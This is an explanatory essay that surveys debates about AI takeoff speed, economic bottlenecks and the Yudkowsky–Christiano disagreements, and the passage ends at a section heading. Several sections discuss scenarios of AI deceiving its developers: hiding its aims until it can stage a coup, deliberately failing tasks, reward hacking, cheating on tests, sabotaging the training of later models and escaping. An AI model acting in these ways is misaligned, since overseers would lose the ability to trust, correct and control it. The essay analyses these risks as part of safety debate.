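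Davidson avoided the problem by forecasting a length of time. Alexander called his own earlier use of "slow takeoff" a mistake and described his 2023 essay as penance for it. The strongest complaint came in September 2024 from the LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would assume the same. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Raemon had no objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thought they had too many syllables to catch on.

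The distinction between speed and continuity has caught on to some extent. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats the two separately and describes continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is. Under this definition, even faster-than-exponential growth can be continuous if it follows a pattern people can anticipate.

### Who came to agree, and on what

The two sides were always closer on speed than their labels suggested. Christiano said in 2018 that hardly anyone in the AI safety community used "slow takeoff" to mean that explosive growth would never come. In September 2021, Yudkowsky said he could imagine a very weird period of three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around", though he expected regulators to stop those systems from building houses. Cotra said in the same conversation that Yudkowsky might not expect the technology to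 be much jumpier than Christiano did.

In January 2024, niplav described Davidson's forecast as quite fast but not very discontinuous, and suspected that takeoff might be a lot faster. Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* says that AI will probably produce large economic value, and attract even larger investment, before it reaches human level. Gao thinks this is probably not a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a disputant's conclusion. He added that a decade earlier it had seemed plausible that nobody would care about human-level AI until the very end. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* warns that better software on existing chips could improve AI faster than society can prepare.

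In the September 2024 discussion of Raemon's post, one commenter said that slow takeoff had largely won the debate. Another, more sympathetic to the opposing view, was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but said that hardly anyone had made strong predictions about that stage and that the expected break would come when AI could do AI research and improve itself. This commenter also offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions, including his output test, would fail, because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. The two therefore agreed mostly about progress up to that point. Smooth progress inside laboratories could even count against Christiano's economic forecast, if new models arrive faster than businesses can put the old ones to use.

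Some people who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back accept that progress will be continuous but not that it will be rapid. Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI, rejected the continuity. In 2023 Christiano tried to show him that the evidence was already shifting towards it. Christiano supposed that an abrupt takeoff could begin when general AI systems were earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold increases in that range. He guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion that year, which is two increases into the range. Under the abrupt view, the chance of reaching that revenue without a takeoff was only two-thirds, while under his own view it was nearly certain. That shifted the odds towards his view by a factor of 1.5, and revenue of $100 billion without a takeoff would raise the factor to 3.

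Byrnes replied that this was never his prediction. His belief in an abrupt takeoff didn't predict the earnings of software he considered a different kind of thing, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He added that anyone could have foreseen $1 billion in revenue, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. Christiano answered that Byrnes still needed existing kinds of AI to stop short of transforming the world, and asked what principle would allow them to have $1 trillion of impact but not $10 trillion. Byrnes expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly assisted skilled people, but said he could be wrong. He had a good case against counting the first $1 billion as evidence against him, but his view requires some limit on the impact of existing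 kinds of AI, and each further tenfold rise in revenue leaves less room for one.

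## The case that bottlenecks will keep the rise gradual

People who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back doubt that its gradual progress will speed up much, and many also expect society to take years or decades to absorb what AI can do. People often conflate these two claims, but the first is about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and the second is about how quickly those abilities will change the wider world.

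Sceptics mainly dispute the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the idea to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In his account, better AIs would use the same chips and roughly the same real-world data more efficiently to build still better AIs, until perhaps ten years of progress fitted into six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but that there is too little evidence to expect it.

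### Automating the whole economy

Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out their alternative in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind tend to describe research as the main way AI will change the world. Erdil and Barnett think AI will change it mainly by doing ordinary work.

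Their evidence comes from American growth statistics. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year. Research paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding publicly funded research brings the figure to about 0.4 points, a fifth of productivity growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

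Economists measure the importance of an input by its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put this at about 0.6 for labour and about a fifth of that for research. If those values stayed constant, doubling the workforce would raise output by about 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling research would raise it by only about 9%. The US also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI that could do both kinds of work would therefore create most of its value outside research.

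A much larger economy could still reinvest its output in more machines, and Erdil and Barnett think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more. They call this a "general automation explosion". Before then, they expect AI to take over jobs incrementally for several years or even decades, in obvious waves of disruption. World output growing at 30% a year would double in under three years, so a world that reached that rate step by step would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

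The growth statistics are a weaker guide to AI research than to research in general, because a better AI can work as an AI researcher, whereas a better drug doesn't produce more chemists. Erdil and Barnett therefore need a separate argument about this feedback loop.

### What AI research needs besides researchers

If research effort were the only input, Erdil and Barnett would consider a software-only explosion about as likely as not. But researchers also learn from experiments, which produce new data and require chips. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it doesn't show how far extra thinking could replace experiments.

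If more research labor can't make up for a shortage of chips for long, a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for experimental results. They would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if it was already working throughout the chip industry and among its suppliers. On this view, AI would have to transform much of the economy before it could improve itself very quickly.

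Some data also has to come from real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that developers of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to run them in real conditions to find failures to learn from. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research before it automates most other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the fourteen tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. Tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They concluded that an AI able to do the whole job could already do most other jobs. However, a medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI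 researcher, whose experiments run on computers. The comparison works better for the other skills Erdil and Barnett mention, such as managing a long project and coordinating with colleagues.

Their last piece of evidence is that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines had already automated much of research without any explosion. This evidence has held up less well, since the evaluation organisation METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed within a year, probably mostly because of AI.

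### Institutions that change at human speed

The best-known statement of the slow-adoption view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that AI would spread through society as other technologies had, and would not behave like a separate species with aims of its own. A normal technology could still be important, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

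Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another year and a half of progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will.

Their example is medicine, where clinical trials would cause much the same delay as in Yudkowsky's vaccine example. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI made discovery a hundred times faster, the total would fall only from ten years to a little over eight. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

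1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Speeding up 20% of the work by a factor of 100 (*p* = 0.2, *s* = 100) makes the whole only about 1.25 times faster. Even when *p* is 0.9, the gain is only about 9 times. It is hard to know how much of the work has to remain slow. According to *AI's most important number has never been measured*, published estimates of the share that must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none of them measures the minimum human share the work requires.

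The economists Jones and Tonetti reached a similar result for the whole economy. In their growth model, the tasks still done by humans, who improve slowly, are "weak links" that hold back everything else. Automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and only 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They fitted the model to past automation, so it is a better guide to a future that continues that history than to one where AI learns most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

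Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent, and they criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. In medicine, they ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. The pace of change therefore depends partly on governments and companies, so it is harder to forecast from AI's abilities alone.

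### Agents and open-ended research

Kapoor and Narayanan's second argument is about ability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and on open-ended ones. AI research includes many tasks of both kinds. An agent can test thousands of ways to make training faster, because a clock and a loss measurement show which ones work. But there is no such automatic test for whether a question is worth pursuing or a project has failed.

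Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for this gap directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

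The agents' logs are more useful than the scores. The agents proposed approaches much like the human authors', then discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with a different model and different agent software reproduced nearly all these failures.

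Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Companies have since released stronger models. More importantly, AI companies need methods that improve their models rather than publishable papers, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concedes that the missing skill may not be necessary for self-improvement.

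Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a test closer to what companies need. They asked recent models to discover a training method as effective as one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one innovation, but its result is harder to dismiss as a matter of academic taste, because success was judged by measurable improvement in the trained model.

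### Objections from people who use AI at work

Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He argued that AI companies mainly care whether a training recipe works and can do without a deep theory of why. He concluded that AI research would suit the persistent search through known ideas that had already brought AI so far in mathematics. Eleven days later, he answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

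A reader named Jim, who used AI every day at his job, asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. What Jim saw at work looked nothing like Patel's account. Patel agreed with much of this. He had argued for a year and a half that AI is less productive because it learns poorly, and he still thought AIs were worse than humans at almost everything. OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but it couldn't edit his videos. In early December he added that AI had not yet automated any white-collar job from end to end (quoted by AdamYedidia, 2026, in *Dwarkesh on public model release*).

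But Patel thought an intelligence explosion could begin before AI had mastered office work. AI could become very good at AI research first, because many of that field's results are easy to check. GPT-6 is still narrow compared with a person, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expected automated researchers to make that much progress again in a single year, and AIs as generally capable as humans to follow.

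This explains why Jim's experience doesn't settle the question, but it is less convincing about what the extra year of progress would bring. Patel himself says that nothing that happened between GPT-3 and GPT-6 fixed the weakness in learning, so another stretch of the same length might not fix it either. Companies also gained far more chips over that period, while a software-only explosion would have to happen without additional chips.

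Cindy Wu objected on X that an AI can only improve a measurement that somebody has defined. In her view, most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't game, then producing the data and practice environments to go with them. She thought Patel had skipped this work by assuming that AI would also automate data production.

Patel replied that good measurements already exist. Pretraining loss is one, and developers could also measure how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel also cited a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public training datasets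 and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so Patel thinks AI systems that do research could do it too.

His answer is strongest for pretraining, which is what the study examined. Wu's objection also applies to the later training that teaches agents to carry out long tasks. That training requires somebody to build the environment and decide what counts as success, and filtering public text doesn't do either.

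### What a sceptic of the explosion has to believe

Slow adoption alone doesn't rule out a software-only explosion. An AI company could automate its own research and make years of progress in months while hospitals and law firms worked much as before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the time until an AI system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world. Evidence that companies adopt AI slowly bears mainly on the second, and Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to bypass slow institutions anyway.

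A sceptic can still expect AI's abilities to grow quickly. Erdil expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid improvement. Progress can be fast because companies keep buying chips and collecting data, even if automated research adds only modestly to it.

A sceptic does have to believe that automating research won't make abilities grow explosively on a fixed stock of chips. That could be because AI remains poor at some necessary part of the research, as the rejected papers suggest. It could also be because the research needs experiments or outside data however clever the AIs are, as Erdil and Barnett argue. Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a position of this kind in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks AI is already making AI research much easier and expects a year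 or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

If Erdil and Barnett are right that better AI depends on more chips and on experience from real workplaces, anything that delays AI's spread through the economy also delays the next improvement in its abilities. If a data centre can instead supply everything the research needs, slow adoption wouldn't delay progress and would mostly affect how much of the change outsiders could see.

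The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive. He writes that, at most, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than proponents of an intelligence explosion expect. He therefore thinks that even sceptics who consider an explosion unlikely should take the possibility seriously in collective decisions about AI.

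## The 2022 lists of agreement and disagreement

In June 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano each published a list of their views. Other researchers could now say which points they accepted, which had been hard with the long chat logs of 2021. Yudkowsky was very pessimistic by then. On 1 April he had announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). His *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on 5 June, gives 43 numbered reasons for pessimism about surviving advanced AI. Two weeks later, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, with little argument for most of the disagreements.

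A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research had already written a private list of objections to Yudkowsky, and found that it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. Both lists included the complaint that Yudkowsky's arguments for a fast takeoff weren't precise enough to justify his confidence. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private. The student's reasons included the effort of writing it up and the fear of looking like a self-important newcomer.

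In August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on all 43 points, in one of the posts that Vika (2022) collected in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. In their summary, they listed nine points under "most agreement", four under "most disagreement" and sixteen under "most controversial". The controversial points included Yudkowsky's claims that many alignment problems appear only above some level of intelligence, and that fast gains in ability would break many safety properties at once. Their ratings are hard to interpret, because team members often accepted a point as stated but doubted that it made AI much more dangerous. One member agreed that AI would not stop at human level but did not agree that it would pass that level abruptly. Another mostly agreed about fast gains but added that they need not be discontinuous.

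### What Christiano accepted

Christiano agreed that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. He thought this could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. Giving AI control of killer robots might bring the coup forward, but he guessed the difference would be less than a year compared with a world that used AI only for research.

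He also expected no "fire alarm", meaning an event that convinces nearly everyone that the danger is close. He thought there would probably be no strong consensus until AI already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year, and that even a consensus might produce a useless response. He also thought most intellectuals wildly overestimated how long AI would take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He expected the transition to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of months.

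A coup of this kind can follow a continuous takeoff, since an AI with hidden aims might wait until it expected to succeed, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2021. Christiano rejected one version of this story, in which AIs hide their abilities while they wait. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training should weed out any system that holds back. People would therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one could design molecular machines. This argument applies better to abilities than to intentions, since an AI can do excellent work without revealing what it plans to do later. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed Christiano's list in December 2023, also found an exception for abilities. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data and then used in one with little could fail on purpose in the second field without training correcting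 it.

### Is there a threshold for self-improvement?

Christiano still expected AI to get gradually better at improving itself, so he denied that "smart enough to improve itself" was a crucial threshold. He thought Yudkowsky expected extremely fast self-improvement to begin before AI could make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research, and he considered that expectation mostly unjustified. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky didn't expect this, Yudkowsky was wrong about which alignment problems humans would have to solve without AI's help.

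Kosoy's review challenged the assumption that self-improvement is an ability like any other. She thought AI might become good at it early, relative to its other abilities, and that it would then quickly dominate further progress. She started from a simple equation for accelerating growth that Christiano himself had favoured, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the current level:

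d*x*/d*t* = *ax*²

Here *x* is AI capability, *t* is time in years and *a* sets the speed. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1. Capability reaches 2 after five years, and the formula reaches infinity five years after that. Real abilities can't become infinite, but the date shows roughly when growth becomes explosive. Suppose also that a different kind of AI, designed specifically for self-improvement, has *a* = 1 and matches the older kind after five years. Capability is still 2 at that moment, with no jump, but it starts growing ten times as fast, and the formula reaches infinity in six months instead of five years.

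Christiano could therefore be right that each system is only slightly better than the one before and still be badly surprised by the pace. But this result depends on a much better design for self-improvement existing. Kosoy inferred from her theoretical work that one does, but one can't confirm this from the equation. She also thought AI still lacked several important properties of human learning, so she expected the process to start later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

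A commenter on her review reached a similar conclusion without assuming a new design. He expected AI to improve gradually until it could do research on its own, because hardware and investment change slowly. After that, he thought superintelligence might be only months away, because AIs think much faster than people. His reasons for expecting gradual improvement mostly don't apply after that point, so years of smooth progress would be weak evidence against a later acceleration.

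### Whether AI helps before it is dangerous

Yudkowsky doubted that weak, safe AI could help enough to matter. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so the leader has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but he thought it only mildly overstated the power required. He thought any AI capable of a pivotal act would already be dangerous, so there would be no safe period in which AI could solve the problem.

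Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that safe AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up resources that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He expected AI to start generating ideas and finding flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI research, and he thought that by the time it could do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. The need for a pivotal act was one of the four points that DeepMind's team rejected most strongly. Some members preferred regulation or human cooperation, possibly with help from narrower AI.

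Speeding up both alignment and capabilities research doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose that at the current pace dangerous AI is six years away and a way to align it is ten years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, they are three and five years away, and dangerous AI still comes first. Alignment research has to gain more from AI than capabilities research does, or companies have to delay dangerous systems until it catches up. Kosoy thought capabilities research might gain more, since it may be much easier to tell an AI exactly what counts as progress there. Christiano acknowledged that AI assistance would not make the problem disappear. He argued only that Yudkowsky could not treat self-improvement as speeding up capabilities research but not alignment research.

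Christiano withdrew part of his claim. He had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else on his list doubted this, and Christiano replied that he had been wrong. He still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with humans', but he expected people to have useful strengths of their own.

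The disagreement came up again in the spring of 2026, when a LessWrong writer reread *AGI Ruin* with current models in mind. Companies were spending billions of dollars to train AI for particular kinds of work, and the writer pointed out that the skills they targeted improved much faster than others. Companies could use the same method to make AI better at catching other models cheating, or at interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One commenter replied that models were still far better at software engineering than at conceptual alignment research. Work with easily checked answers might be enough for AI to improve itself, but much of the work needed for safety was harder to check.

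Another commenter argued that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so AI researchers can run more of them for the same money. The first commenter's side answered that these results weren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Christiano was right that AI would become useful to safety researchers before it could overpower humanity, but these examples don't show that it can do the hardest part of their work in time.

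In 2022, DeepMind's team had identified a related crux, which was whether AI would become useful for alignment before or after it became capable of advanced deception. About a year later, Vika, who ran the survey, said that deception seemed to be lagging a little behind usefulness so far, judging by work such as model-written tests and critiques, but she warned that this could change.

### Learning before the first critical try

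Yudkowsky's best-known claim in the list is that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He argued that after a bad enough failure, nobody would be left to learn from it. He thought alignment was possible in principle. If people had unlimited attempts, he expected them to work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound, and he thought that with a textbook from a century in the future they might build a safe superintelligence in six months.

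Christiano accepted that alignment had to work on the first critical try, but he objected to a stronger claim that he thought Yudkowsky often slipped into, that earlier experiments and failures can't teach anything about alignment. Researchers already had small models that exhibited alignment failures, unmet standards for interpretability, and unanswered theoretical questions, and they could make progress on all of these by trial and error. But nothing forced them to succeed before continuing, since a company can build a valuable product without solving alignment. Christiano therefore thought the need to get it right the first time made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

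*AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would be enough. One of his arguments concerns an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. Without other information, he guessed that around half of alignment problems would first appear after this one, when AI had already begun to hide them. To prepare, researchers would have to predict the later problems, reproduce them early in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

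Christiano answered that researchers could study deception in advance. If they failed to solve it, they would die before the later problems mattered, and if they solved it, they could observe those problems. This is a good reply to the claim that deception hides half the problems, but it still requires a solution that works on systems more capable than those used to develop it.

Four DeepMind researchers commented on Yudkowsky's point about the critical try, and all mostly agreed with it. Two still called it misleading and cited Christiano's distinction. Another noted that it becomes a truism if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction. The graduate student with the private list disagreed with both men about commercial pressure, arguing that some products might not work unless their makers solved alignment problems first. For example, nobody could sell a smart power grid that kept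 doing unsafe things. Companies would therefore have an incentive to fix visible misbehaviour, but less incentive to fix a system that behaves well until it can seize control.

One reader of Christiano's list suggested an intermediate position. Even if researchers learned everything they could beforehand, there might still be an ongoing risk of irrecoverable failure once AI was powerful enough. The total risk would depend on how long AI assistants then took to solve alignment. A risk of 2% a month, for example, would add up to about 11% over six months and 52% over three years. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to learn, but it can also prolong their exposure to systems they don't yet know how to control.

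### What a laboratory demonstration could prove

Christiano defended his view in more detail on 11 December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing, little time was left and progress in alignment was hard to measure. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study it in the laboratory beforehand. If AI learned to behave well in training so that it could pursue other aims later, he thought researchers had a better than even chance of studying that too.

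Alfour feared that their methods would stop working outside the laboratory. For example, an AI that can take notes on the internet might start storing important information there, and interpretability tools that examine only the numbers inside the model would miss it. Christiano asked why this change should arrive at about the same time as a catastrophe. Alfour replied that he expected the change to cause the catastrophe. His answer is coherent, but an AI doesn't need superhuman ability to take notes, so researchers can test this particular failure with weaker systems.

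They also discussed what evidence would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano imagined an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well as it becomes more capable, then disables the overseer once it can, with no earlier failed attempts. He thought this would convince the leading companies that good behaviour in weaker systems was not enough. If the risk looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months. In his typical scenario of serious danger, he expected a delay of one to two years.

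Alfour doubted that companies would find bad behaviour in a laboratory compelling, and he thought a real AI would not attempt a coup until it could succeed. Christiano admitted that his plan could fail. People might see the demonstration but not know how to fix the problem, and gain only a short delay. The first deceptive AI might also appear without such a warning. Or human reviewers might train an AI not to overpower people of their own ability, but the training might fail once the AI was far more capable than they were. His hope therefore depended on researchers being able to produce the warning and on companies using it to slow down.

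### Training as intelligence rises

Yudkowsky also argued that the good behaviour an AI learns in training would have to persist under drastically different conditions. Developers can't let an AI attempt to kill them, observe the result and correct it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous. The system they eventually use would be much more intelligent and have options that the weaker one never had. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of difference between training and use a distribution shift.

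Christiano thought developers could avoid most of this shift by continuing to train an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so that each version is close to the last. They wouldn't have to train a weak AI once and hope that its good behaviour survives in a superintelligence. A member of DeepMind's team similarly asked why anyone would rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions instead of training for it in those conditions. Another member mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim because it seemed to rely on Soares's sharp left turn.

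Continuous training makes an AI's ability grow in smaller steps, but the AI still reaches a point where it first has a real chance to defeat its creators. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happens when it becomes strong enough to defeat them. Researchers can stage such a chance in a toy setting, but he expected training there to produce shallow fixes that a superintelligence would break. Christiano's reply is more convincing for problems that grow with ability, such as an AI learning to exploit its reviewers' mistakes, than for a choice that an AI first faces when a mistake would already be fatal.

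Yudkowsky and Christiano both used biology to support their expectations. Yudkowsky returned to human evolution, which Soares also used as an example of goals that fail to carry over. Christiano preferred to compare AI training to animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would probably succeed across the present range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme, he thought it might work far beyond that range before breaking down. Kosoy objected that the humans might learn to game whatever measure the breeders used.

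In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano proposed something close to his breeding programme. One part of an AI model would propose plans and another would help humans judge whether the plans were safe, with both parts learning from the same data. Christiano asked what would stop the supervisor from recognising a new way to take power if the planner could work one out. Alfour never identified a mechanism that convinced Christiano. Alfour also worried that an AI working with tools and other AIs could become part of a larger system that pursued an aim none of its parts represented. Christiano broadly agreed that human feedback and interpretability would not help much with that danger.

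### The 2025 dispute over a discontinuity

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the old disagreement resurfaced in its reviews. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, called the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defended the book against her review. In a comment on that post, she conceded that she should have been more careful in using the term "foom" for what the book's argument required, but maintained that its scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

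This is Christiano's objection in another form. If the first dangerous AI differs only slightly from its predecessors, people should have learned a great deal from those earlier systems and may also have their help. A radical discontinuity would explain why that wasn't enough, but the book's broader conclusion doesn't logically require one. Early lessons could also fail to transfer because AI had learned to conceal its aims, or because many small improvements came too quickly for anyone to study them. Critics who reject the discontinuity still have to address both possibilities.

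The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger said the book's view was that present-day safety work is insufficient, but that critics often took it to be that such work is irrelevant because today's AI is so unlike a superintelligence. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that the work was insufficient, even with help from nearly human-level AI and extra time gained by restraining AI systems that nobody fully trusted. One reader asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be enough.

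A serious chance that safety work will be insufficient is a good reason for caution, but the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) that building superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone needs a much stronger case. Shlegeris made this point to Bensinger in a private exchange that Bensinger's page reproduces. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's explanation of the basic danger but similarly complains that it left crucial counterarguments unanswered. Rohin Shah, who now leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument for catastrophic misalignment by default, though he thought the existing arguments made it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

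MacAskill's estimate of the danger was lower partly because he expected a milder acceleration. His best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, one year would bring as much progress as three to five years at the current rate. He still gave a 10 to 20% chance to much larger accelerations, and he put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10%, depending on the definition. He rejected Bensinger's suggestion that he wanted governments to sit back, and said he wanted them to have the option of slowing AI down.

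MacAskill also leaned towards thinking that somewhat faster progress in 2025 would be mildly good. If automated research began earlier, it would have fewer chips, so the acceleration might be more gradual and society would notice the danger sooner. He even thought it would have been good if researchers had reached human-level efficiency in AI software at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began. One commenter disagreed because a slow intelligence explosion would then have started before anybody had considered alignment, and a gradual takeoff helps only if somebody spends the extra time on safety.

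### Smooth ability and sharply rising danger

The writer who reread *AGI Ruin* in 2026 thought the previous four years had fit Christiano's list much better than Yudkowsky's. AI companies had improved their models step by step, so methods used for one version only had to be made to work on the next, rather than carried directly from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. The writer also saw no sign yet of the sharp gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected to break many safety properties at once. Months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but this was still an acceleration rather than a single leap.

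One commenter objected that danger could rise sharply while ability rose smoothly. He compared the risk to a ReLU, a function used in neural networks that turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged:

danger = max(0, *c*)

Suppose *c* measures how close AI is to being able to take over, and it rises by one unit a month from −50. The measured danger stays at zero for fifty months and then starts to climb, even though the underlying ability has risen at the same rate throughout. In the commenter's illustration, the first two models look harmless, and their developers feel confident in their tests but are slightly less sure about the third model. The fourth cheats on its tests until the company starts using it internally, then interferes with the training of later models and escapes.

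The formula shows that if danger depends on a threshold, a record of harmless releases is poor evidence about the next one. Developers may still get warning if they can measure *c* directly, for example by testing whether a model can deceive its reviewers, find weaknesses in its surroundings or work for long periods without help. A developer who saw those abilities rising steadily could stop before they became dangerous. How much time this gives depends on how accurately the tests measure ability and how quickly the developer acts on the results.

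Another commenter on the 2026 re-reading thought the tests were becoming less reliable. Anthropic's assurance that its models had no hidden aims relied substantially on evidence that they weren't yet capable of hiding them. That evidence weakened as the models improved, and the commenter thought the company's own reports showed it had less and less reason to be confident. Smooth progress gives developers time to correct only the mistakes they can detect, and a model slightly better at deception can make mistakes harder to detect.

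## Whether abilities arrive smoothly as models grow: GPT-3 to GPT-4

A model's pretraining loss can fall smoothly while the skills people care about appear suddenly. If abilities follow loss closely, developers can anticipate a dangerous system by training smaller ones first. Otherwise, a smooth loss curve offers little reassurance, which is why Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about what such curves would look like near general intelligence.

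### The 2020 power law

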